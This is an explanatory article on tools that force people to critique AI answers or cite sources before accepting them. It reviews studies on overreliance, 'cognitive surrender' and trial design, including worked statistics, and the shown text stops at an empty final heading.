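# Training human judgement with tools that require critique and cited sources

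## What these tools ask of people, and why AI output makes them matter

Some classroom and workplace software requires people to raise an objection to a claim, answer a question about it, or cite a source that supports it before they can accept it. Educators used such steps long before chatbots existed, mostly to teach reading and argument. The steps now have a second use, checking AI output, because generative AI produces large amounts of fluent text and users have to find the mistakes themselves.

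*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a nurse who had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes. She then checked the text against her hospital's guidelines, although ChatGPT did not require her to. Suppose one sentence had told patients to test their blood again an hour after treating a low sugar reading, when the hospital's guidelines said fifteen minutes. That sentence would have read as smoothly as the rest, and a nurse in a hurry could have printed the pamphlet without checking it.

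Another tool might show the nurse the same draft but keep the "accept" button locked until she completes two steps. First, she has to write down one objection. She might write that an hour seems a long time to wait or that the tone is too formal, and either reply opens the next screen. There she has to cite a source for each instruction and include the passage that supports it. This requires her to open the guideline, where she finds a wait of fifteen minutes. Requiring a source exposes the error if she opens the right document and reads it, whereas requiring an objection exposes it only if she already has some idea of how long a patient should wait.

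### The demands, and how to sort them

Forced critique requires a person to state an objection, an assumption or a doubt about a claim before going on. Forced citation requires them to attach a source, and ideally the supporting passage. Both are cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick acceptance and require a mental act before the person can proceed. Some researchers also count a compulsory wait, though a wait only gives people the chance to think. These features are usually meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. A badly designed step can also cause underreliance, which means rejecting answers that are right, so any fair measure has to count both.

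A forcing step doesn't have to check the quality of what people write. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes one condition in which users get prompts about the assumptions behind an AI-written plan and another in which they get "what if" questions. Neither the prompts nor the questions have right or wrong answers. The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

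These tools differ in when they require work from people, and the timing matters when choosing one. Requiring work before the AI answers, such as writing down one's own answer, protects people's judgement from the AI's influence but takes time even on questions that the AI gets right. Requiring it afterwards gives people a specific claim to examine, but by then they have read a persuasive case for it. Some systems build the work into the answer by phrasing the AI's explanation as a question.

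Whether the person or the AI writes the critique and finds the sources also matters. An AI can write objections the user would never have thought of and attach citations. The user may then accept the objections as readily as the original answer, without opening the citations.

The buyer also has to decide whether the tool is meant to improve assisted performance, which is how well people judge while using it, or retained skill, which is how well they judge once it is gone. A hospital that needs correct pamphlets can leave the locked button in place permanently. A nursing school needs graduates who will check a pamphlet on a ward whose software has no such button, and it can learn little about whether they will from good results with the tool switched on.

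| Tool | When the demand comes | Who does the work | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one's own answer before the AI's appears | Before | Person | Assisted performance |
| AI explanation phrased as a question | During | Machine asks, person answers | Assisted performance |
| Stating an objection or assumption | After | Person | Either |
| Attaching a source and its supporting passage | After | Person | Either |
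| AI-written critique of an answer or a draft | After | Machine writes, person weighs | Assisted performance |
| Lessons in lateral reading (leaving a page to see what other sources say about it) or in mapping arguments | Before, often with no AI present | Person | Retained skill |

### From checklists to AI that challenges its users

The idea of a forcing function comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison*. A checklist makes a crew or surgical team confirm each item before they go on. A diagnostic time-out is a set pause in which a doctor reconsiders the working diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied the term to AI-assisted decisions and compared forcing functions with the more common practice of explaining the AI's recommendation to users.

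History teaching has a separate tradition of source criticism. Students learn to ask who wrote an account and why, what sources the writer used, how other accounts differ, and which to believe. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) begins from those questions. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, and his colleagues had observed a professor of American history asking the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot offered a "general consensus" that Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy and owned slaves. Sarkar argues that nobody can mark such a reply simply right or wrong, and that most readers lack the professor's training in weighing it.

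Sarkar proposes that AI should act as a "provocateur". It would point out thin arguments, ask about assumptions and offer counterarguments, whereas an assistant would draft the report. If asked about Jefferson, it might return an argument map, a diagram of which reasons and objections bear on which claim, or help the reader judge the authority of its sources. As evidence that software can teach this sort of thinking, he cites work in education, including Gavriel Salomon's from 1988. Salomon's program asked students questions as they read and produced lasting gains in comprehension.

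The article is an argument and reports no experiment. Sarkar concedes that classroom results may not carry over to offices, that constant criticism would frustrate users, and that designers still had to settle how many provocations to show and when. He also cares less about factual error than many builders of checking tools do. In a note to the extended version, he complains that peer review forced him to include a passage on techniques for correctness, such as models that cite verifiable text. His provocateur writes the criticism for users, who can skim it, whereas forced critique requires users to write their own, which they may do badly.

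### What people do when nothing stops them

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how people use an AI that is sometimes wrong when nothing requires them to check it. In three preregistered experiments, the two Wharton School researchers gave a total of 1,372 participants seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every item has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the classic example: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents feels right, even though it would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

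Participants could consult a chat assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the others, each time with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. The second gave some participants a 30-second limit. The third paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry to a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table gives the share of puzzles that participants solved.

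| Experiment and condition | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory, no time limit | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit* | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30-second limit* | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*In these rows the two AI columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice.

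Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for a pattern in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny, and their accuracy rises and falls with the AI's. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong answer was always the tempting one and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles, so some of the followers would have gone wrong unaided. The comparison between randomised groups is a cleaner measure, and it shows that accuracy fell from 45.8% without the assistant to 31.5% when the assistant was wrong. That 14-point loss is an average that includes the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

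The assistant also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those who did not, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. A related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)*, found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance.

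With payment and feedback, the share of wrong AI answers that participants rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they became slightly more willing to follow correct ones. But Shaw and Nave gave the two together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Employers can also offer instant feedback only where someone already knows the right answer. No group had to state an objection or attach a source.

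Other features of the design limit how far the results generalise. GPT-4o erred on half of its answers because the experimenters told it to, and most people would tolerate far fewer errors at work. Each participant took part only once. The puzzles test one narrow kind of reasoning, and *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that psychologists have long criticised the Cognitive Reflection Test, partly because so many people have already seen the classic items. The experiments give good evidence that access to a wrong answer can make people reason worse than they would alone, but they do not estimate how often this happens in an ordinary working day.

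Lee and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary work, but with weaker methods. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. The workers reported thinking critically in 555 of these, about 59%. The odds that a worker reported critical thinking were roughly halved with each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher with each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task. Workers who generally reflected on their work also tended to report more critical thinking, but general trust in AI did not predict it.

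The free-text replies show what the workers meant by checking. In them, 114 people mentioned comparing AI output with outside material. Only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. A forced citation step would depend on that behaviour if the AI supplied the references. Forty-four said time was an obstacle. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and reported having little time to think about the result.

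These findings are self-reported. The researchers did not test whether anyone's output was correct, and they gave participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have raised the 59%. Some participants also confused less effort overall with less effort spent on critical thinking. Lee and colleagues state that the correlations do not establish causation. A worker may trust the AI because the task is easy and the AI has handled it well before, in which case a light check is sensible. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found only 21 papers on AI among 584 empirical studies, and those 21 also relied overwhelmingly on self-report. The review looked only for harms, so it cannot show the balance of good and bad effects.

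### Why an interruption might help, and what it cannot supply

The case for forcing functions rests on an old idea in psychology, that people are "cognitive misers" who save mental effort where they can. Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and holds that people seldom start the slow kind when they already have a plausible answer. A chatbot nearly always supplies one. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) adds the hypothesis that each time a student hands a problem to AI, handing over the next one becomes more automatic. On this account, a forcing function works by making an answer take more effort to accept. If a person has to write something before clicking "accept", even the easiest route requires some thought, and some people will go on to examine the answer.

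The theory explains why people might start to think, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the right answer. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. About a quarter of the rejections therefore ended in error, on puzzles that need only school arithmetic. Under time pressure, failed rejections outnumbered successful ones by more than two to one, though some of the failures may have been timeouts, which the experimenters counted as wrong answers.

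Specialised work makes the difficulty worse. In the survey, 58 of the 319 workers described barriers to inspecting AI answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject. One said it is hard to tell whether the AI is right about translations or mathematics problems outside one's knowledge. A compulsory objection box does not help that person, who will write something vague and move on, perhaps with more confidence than before. Forcing functions may also be least helpful to the people who most need them. Shaw and Nave found that people low in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, were more prone to surrender. *To Trust or to Think* found that forcing functions mainly benefited people high in need for cognition.

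Forced citation has an advantage here because it makes people look up what they don't know. A new clerk with no training in diabetes care could find the fifteen-minute rule in the hospital's guideline, if the tool required a supporting passage and the clerk knew which document to trust. Choosing that document is also a skill, and a clerk who searches the web for a page that agrees with the draft may well find one even when the draft is wrong.

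## How to tell whether judgement has improved

To tell whether the locked button had improved its nurses' judgement of AI drafts, a hospital would have to compare them with nurses who worked without the button. It would have to count both the errors nurses caught and the good drafts they rejected, because a nurse who rejected every draft would catch every error but produce no pamphlets.

### Four outcomes and the measures they give

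Whenever a person judges an AI answer, one of four things happens.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Older research on automation has other names for the two mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, uses "misuse" for accepting wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting right advice. Four measures follow from the table:

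- Accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers
- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- Discernment = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and three people judge them all. Person A accepts all 100 answers. Person B rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. Person C rejects 16 wrong answers and 24 right ones.

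| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 72% |
| Overreliance | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Discernment | 0 points | 50 points | 50 points |

A scores 80% without exercising any judgement, so an accuracy figure means little unless we also know how often the AI was right. C catches the most errors and would rank first in any study that reported only overreliance, but is less accurate than A.

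B and C discern equally well. Both accept right answers 50 points more often than wrong ones, and they differ only in how readily they reject answers. A tool that turned B into C would make B more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news, addresses this problem by reporting a second measure, "skepticism bias", which compares people's errors on true items with their errors on false ones. B errs on 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and C errs on 30% and 20%.

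*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to measure people's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general tendency to accept it. The usual index of ability, d′, is 1.53 for B and 1.37 for C, which does not quite agree with the simple subtraction. Differences of that size between measures are a reason to choose one before seeing the data.

### When checking pays

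Now suppose a better AI is right on 95 answers in 100, and B still rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. B catches 3 of the 5 errors but also rejects, on average, 9.5 right answers, and so scores 88.5%. A scores 95% by accepting everything. B's discernment is still 50 points, but there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

Accuracy counts the two mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. A wrong waiting time in a diabetes pamphlet could harm a patient, whereas rejecting a correct sentence costs a few minutes with the guideline. For every hundred answers, B's checking prevents 3 missed errors and causes 9.5 wrong rejections. It therefore pays only if a missed error costs more than 9.5 ÷ 3, or about 3.2, times as much as a wrong rejection. In general, checking beats accepting everything when

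cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a wrong rejection > (*a* × *U*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) × (1 − *O*))

where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *U* is underreliance and *O* is overreliance. With the weaker AI, the threshold for B was only 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. With the better one, replacing B with the more suspicious C would catch one more error at the price of 19 more wrong rejections. A hospital might accept that price for insulin doses and refuse it for the wording of a greeting.

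The formula leaves out the time B spends checking answers that turn out to be fine, which should count against the benefit. It also assumes that B's rates don't change as errors become rarer, but research on rare targets gives reasons to doubt that.

### Trials that ask for a first answer

People who reject a wrong answer do not always find the right one, as Shaw and Nave found with their puzzles. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's, and then ask for a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because someone who agrees with an AI that gave the same answer is not clearly relying on it. It then calculates how often people switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was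 wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two measures.

*Beyond AI advice* can use a person's recorded first answers to work out how accurate their final answers will be. Final accuracy is the sum of the shares of cases where both the person and the AI were right, where only the person was right and kept their answer, and where only the AI was right and the person switched. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the person follows right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time, final accuracy is 48% + 8.4% + 22.4%, or 78.8%.

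A person working with an AI can do far better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies test only whether the person and the AI together beat the person alone. This pair would pass that test, although the person would have done better to copy the AI every time. A trial should compare the pair with both the person alone and the AI alone.

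If a trial of a cognitive forcing tool requires everyone to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, the control group gets part of the treatment, because answering first is itself a cognitive forcing function. Shaw and Nave avoided this by measuring unaided accuracy in a separate group. Analysing only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's also leaves out those where both make the same mistake, which a tool that makes people open a source should help with.

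### What a fair trial needs

Testing whether people's judgement has improved requires knowing which answers are wrong, and in practice that means planting errors. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones and occur about as often. If experts find that 5% of a hospital's AI-written instructions are wrong, a trial in which half are wrong will probably make nurses look more vigilant than they are on the ward.

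The evidence that people miss more of what is rare comes from studies of people examining images. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, reported that readers missed cancers at a prevalence of 1% that they found when half of the cases had cancer. The comparison was imperfect because the readers saw the low-prevalence cases in what they thought was their normal work and the high-prevalence cases in an obvious experiment. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false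 alarms rose.

When threats in baggage are rare, searchers are less likely to detect them and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Much of this is a change in how readily people report a target, though the paper adds that searchers also look at fewer objects. Slowing people down may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, in which forcing slower responses did not raise detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they also brought more false alarms. The effect may differ in size when people read a chatbot's paragraph instead of scanning an X-ray, but designers who rely on a compulsory wait should test it with rare errors.

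Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a checking tool, or whose manager chooses them for it, may already be more careful than others. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study without random assignment. The researchers gave a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail to some classes in a French middle school, chosen by timetable. Two days later, they set all the pupils science problems to solve with a chatbot. Of 162 pupils, they excluded 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test and 19 who did not finish all six problems, leaving 76 workshop pupils and 40 controls. The workshop group averaged 11.4 out of 20 and the control group 10.3. This gap is small enough that a difference in science ability, or in which pupils were absent, could account for some of it.

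The control pupils had no other session in place of the workshop, so part of the gain could have come from spending two more hours thinking about chatbots, whatever the lesson contained. A control group that spends equal time on a plausible alternative avoids this problem. In a test of a forcing tool, the control group might reread each answer for as long as the other group spends writing objections. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra time spent on each answer rather than from learning to criticise.

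A trial also needs several tests to cover what a buyer wants to know. A test with the tool switched on measures assisted performance, and one with the forcing step removed but AI answers still on the screen measures retained skill. Repeating the second test some weeks later shows whether the skill lasts, and using new material, such as travel advice for nurses who practised on diabetes pamphlets, measures transfer. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils once, with the chatbot available, and call for later studies of retention, transfer and performance without it.

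In the validation study for *GLAT* (2024), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about generative AI, participants did one task alone and then a similar one with a chatbot. The first task gives a baseline for each person, but some of any improvement on the second may come from practice. A study could separate the effect of practice from that of the chatbot by having half of the participants use the chatbot first, or by including a group that never uses it.

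### How many people

Suppose a trial aims to detect a fall in overreliance from 64% to 48%, the size of the effect in the 2021 forcing experiment, *To Trust or to Think*. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of announcing one that does not exist, counting changes in either direction. If each person judges one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is approximately

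*n* = 7.85 × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ (0.64 − 0.48)² ≈ 147

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions and is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from unrounded values. The bracket measures how much individual judgements vary, and the last term is the square of the expected fall. Because of that square, detecting a smaller fall takes many more people. A fall half as large, from 64% to 56%, needs about 585 people per group. A delayed test also needs extra people to allow for dropout. If a quarter drop out, 147 becomes 196.

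Asking each person for more judgements reduces the number of people needed, but only partly, because a person who accepts one wrong answer is likely to accept the next. If each person judged five wrong answers and the correlation between those judgements were 0.3, about 65 people per group would be enough. But at a realistic error rate of 5%, each person would have to read about a hundred answers to see five wrong ones, and tired readers may check less. A trial of this size can also miss harm. With one judgement each, detecting a rise in underreliance from 10% to 15% would take about 680 people per group. Each person will judge many more right answers than wrong ones, which lowers that number, but researchers should still calculate it before they report that a tool has no side effects.

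### Why a questionnaire cannot replace the test

A questionnaire takes much less work than the methods above. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) develops one called the critical thinking in AI use scale. It has 13 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five concern verification, such as "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear". Four concern the motivation to understand how AI works, and four reflection on its ethical and social effects. A person could therefore raise their score by thinking more about AI's environmental impact, without getting any better at checking its answers.

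The scale does well on the usual requirements for a questionnaire. Across six studies with 1,341 people, the items fell into the same three groups in separate samples. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of .70 between two sittings a week apart and .65 over two weeks. They were almost unrelated to a measure of the wish to make a good impression. They correlated at .70 with a general questionnaire on critical thinking, but that shows only that people describe themselves similarly on both.

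The most useful evidence comes from the sixth study, in which 191 adults judged 12 statements presented by a chatbot. Six were true and six false, and half came with a link to a page that held the relevant evidence. The others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or none. Accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher for each additional point on the scale. The scale therefore predicts performance, which few questionnaires in this field have been shown to do, but it explained only 6% of the variation between people, too little to identify which nurses will miss an error.

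It is also unclear what this association reflects. Participants could answer "Unsure", but the researchers scored that as wrong, even when a statement's link was broken and doubt was sensible. People who prefer to give a definite answer would score higher under this rule even if their judgement was no better. Overall scale scores reliably predicted accuracy when a relevant source was missing, but not when one was available. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. They may have, but the researchers did not measure what participants already knew about the topics, and they relied on participants' own reports of how much they had checked. In an earlier study of 376 people, the scale had no reliable relation to a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, one of several disagreements between tests of reasoning.

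The largest gap for anyone assessing a tool is that none of the six studies trained anybody. They compare people with one another at a given time, so they cannot show that a person's score rises when their judgement improves. Scores could rise without better judgement, because someone who has spent a term with software that demands objections knows how they are supposed to answer "I often check AI content". The reassuring result on whether people answer to make a good impression came from paid strangers online, who had less reason to please than students facing a teacher. Training could also lower scores, if people learn what proper checking involves and realise how little of it they do.

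Other studies have found little correlation between self-ratings and performance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that measured the same people's self-rated and tested knowledge of AI, and found a correlation of .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156). This evidence is weak because all three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. It also concerns knowledge about AI rather than the ability to judge an answer. Clerc and colleagues found correlations of .01 and .04 between pupils' questionnaire scores and their marks, but one questionnaire had not been validated for that age group and the other asked about thinking in general.

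Questionnaires are better for finding out why people do not check. Lee and colleagues learned from workers' own accounts that time pressure and unfamiliar subjects were among the reasons. They could not have learned this from a table of accepted and rejected answers.

Records of what people do are better evidence than what they say about themselves, but they can also mislead. After accepting a prompt that left out important information, workshop pupils in the French study asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the control group, but they gained only about one mark in twenty. A tool that logs written objections or opened sources may show a similar change in behaviour, so its buyer still needs to know how many wrong answers people accepted and how many right ones they rejected.

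## Making people think before they see the AI's answer

People write objections and open the cited sources after reading the AI's answer, which may already have shaped what they think. Some tools try to prevent this by holding back the answer, or part of the reasoning behind it, so that people start thinking for themselves.

This delay could take several forms for the nurse with the diabetes pamphlet. In an answer-first design, she types how long a patient should wait before testing again, say fifteen minutes. The tool then shows her the AI's answer, an hour, and lets her keep or change hers. The disagreement gives her a reason to find out which answer is right. If she had also guessed an hour, the match would only have reassured her.

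A compulsory wait requires less of the user. The screen shows a message that the AI is processing her question, and the answer appears after 30 seconds. She may use the time to form a guess to compare with the AI's reasons, or she may do something else. An on-request design requires even less, because she can press a button to see the answer immediately. The argument for this design is that people sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, and may read advice more carefully when they have asked for it.

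With a partial explanation, the nurse sees the AI's answer immediately but only some of the reasoning, and has to work out the rest. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) describes the reverse, in which people first get explanatory information without the recommendation. It objects that this information still explains only the machine's own decision. For example, notes supporting an hour's wait would not help the nurse assess a fifteen-minute wait.

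### The meal experiment

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the first three designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not in the picture and 12 who saw only designs the paper does not cover, which left 199 for analysis.

Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on the first choice and about 1% of the time on both.

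The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which never had much. Given a plate of rice, chicken and peas, it might have missed the rice and suggested replacing the peas. Anyone who looked at the plate could have seen the rice, so these errors were easier to catch than a wrong number in a medical pamphlet.

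Some participants had no AI. Others used one of two plain designs, which showed the AI's suggestion at once, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour match for four possible replacements. One of these also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI's confidence was low. The remaining participants used one of the three forcing designs. Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block and three wrong AI suggestions per block. The table groups the results for the two plain designs together, and does the same for the three forcing designs.

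| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person made a different mistake | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: person found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, and the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient. That is a better result than on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where about a quarter of the people who rejected a wrong answer still went wrong. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people given plain explanations did 41 points worse than with no AI, and forcing recovered only 19 of those points.

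The benefit was also smaller on the complete task. When the AI was wrong, people got both choices right 3% of the time with plain explanations, 9% with forcing and 18% with no AI. On this stricter measure, overreliance was 30% with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives a buyer no reason to choose a tool that makes people answer first over one that makes them wait. But it was too small to settle whether the designs differ, because participants were split among nine designs, including three that the paper leaves out, with fewer than 50 people per design on average.

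### Why the total barely moved

The researchers had predicted that forcing would improve performance over all the questions, and it did not. The scores for finding the right ingredient were 56% and 57%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the reported averages imply how well people did on the rest:

- Plain explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%
- Forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

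Forcing therefore seems to have lowered people's scores by 5 points on the questions that the AI got right. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong adds 4.75 points to the total, and a loss of 5 points on the other three quarters removes 3.75, for a net rise of one point. The 5-point loss is calculated from reported averages, and the researchers did not test it. Each total has a standard error of about 2 points, so the loss could be due to chance.

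Judging by the same figures, forcing seems to have made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. When the AI was right, choosing the right ingredient meant agreeing with it, so discernment was 72 − 64 = 8 points with plain explanations and 67 − 48 = 19 points with forcing, which is still poor.

The balance changes with a more accurate AI. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and people behave as they did in the experiment:

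- Plain explanations: 0.95 × 72 + 0.05 × 8 = 68.8%
- Forcing: 0.95 × 67 + 0.05 × 27 = 65.0%

When the AI is right 95% of the time, forcing lowers the total by almost 4 points. On these figures, the two approaches give the same total when the AI is right about 79% of the time, and above that forcing loses more right answers than it gains. By the break-even reasoning of the previous section, forcing with the better AI is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about five times as much harm as a lost right answer. If the 5-point loss was due to chance and the true loss is zero, forcing still helps at 95%, but by only about one answer in a hundred.

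Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain. Suppose a tool could flag 10 answers in every hundred, and those 10 included 4 of the 5 errors. Using forcing on them would gain 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 right answers and lose 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. The net gain is about half an answer per hundred, which is worth having if the errors are dangerous, and people avoid the delay on the other 90. This approach depends on the AI's uncertainty being a good guide to its mistakes, and people might trust the unflagged answers more than they should.

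### Holding back part of the explanation

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies of partial explanations. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

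This counts against the idea that people check better when a tool makes them fill in missing reasons. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. They ran five studies with 731 people and found that overreliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

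Withholding part of an explanation can add work without directing attention to the AI's mistake. Suppose an AI recommends going from A to D through B in a network. A full explanation lists the two lengths on that route, 4 and 5, beside those on the route through C, 3 and 4. Anyone can add them up and see that 7 is shorter than 9. If the tool shows only the lengths for the recommended route, the person has to find the other route and its lengths, and some won't bother.

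The explanations in the meal experiment were less useful for checking the AI's answers. They gave the merits of each proposed replacement but didn't mention the ingredient the AI had missed, which people could discover only by comparing the AI's list with the photograph. This may be why plain explanations did so badly there. A designer who can provide an explanation that exposes errors should probably show all of it, and reserve forcing for cases where no such explanation exists.

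### Who benefits, and who objects

Forcing people to think first could widen the gap between those who already like to think hard and those who don't. To check for this, Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition with four questions and split the participants at the median score. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition: plain | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: plain | Low: forcing |
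|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made both choices correctly | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

The paper concludes that forcing helped the high group more. The two groups made nearly equal gains in finding the ingredient (21 and 17 points), and both gains were statistically significant. But on the complete task, the high group gained 9 points and the low group only 3. Overreliance also fell more in the high group, by 20 points compared with 13, and only the high group's fall was significant. The low group had followed the AI less often to begin with, but this didn't reflect better judgement, because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient.

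A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ. The researchers tested each group separately and did not report a test of the difference. On the complete task, the gains differ by 6 points, with an uncertainty of about 4 points either way based on the published standard errors, so the difference could be chance. One reading is that forcing makes most people look again at the plate, but fewer make the sustained effort needed to choose the best replacement.

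The studies of partial explanations had similar results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people high in need for cognition gained more from the AI's explanations. A school or employer that introduces cognitive forcing should therefore check the results for less motivated users separately, because an average could hide that they gained little.

The abstract of *To Trust or to Think* also reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is weaker than the abstract implies. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more difficult. The small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant.

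The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could be because the better designs were less pleasant, but it would also happen if trusting people followed the AI more under every design. Dislike was clearer in the high group, whose trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing and whose willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The low group's ratings did not change reliably. If this holds elsewhere, the people who gain most from forcing may also be the most likely to want it switched off.

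### When to open the chatbot

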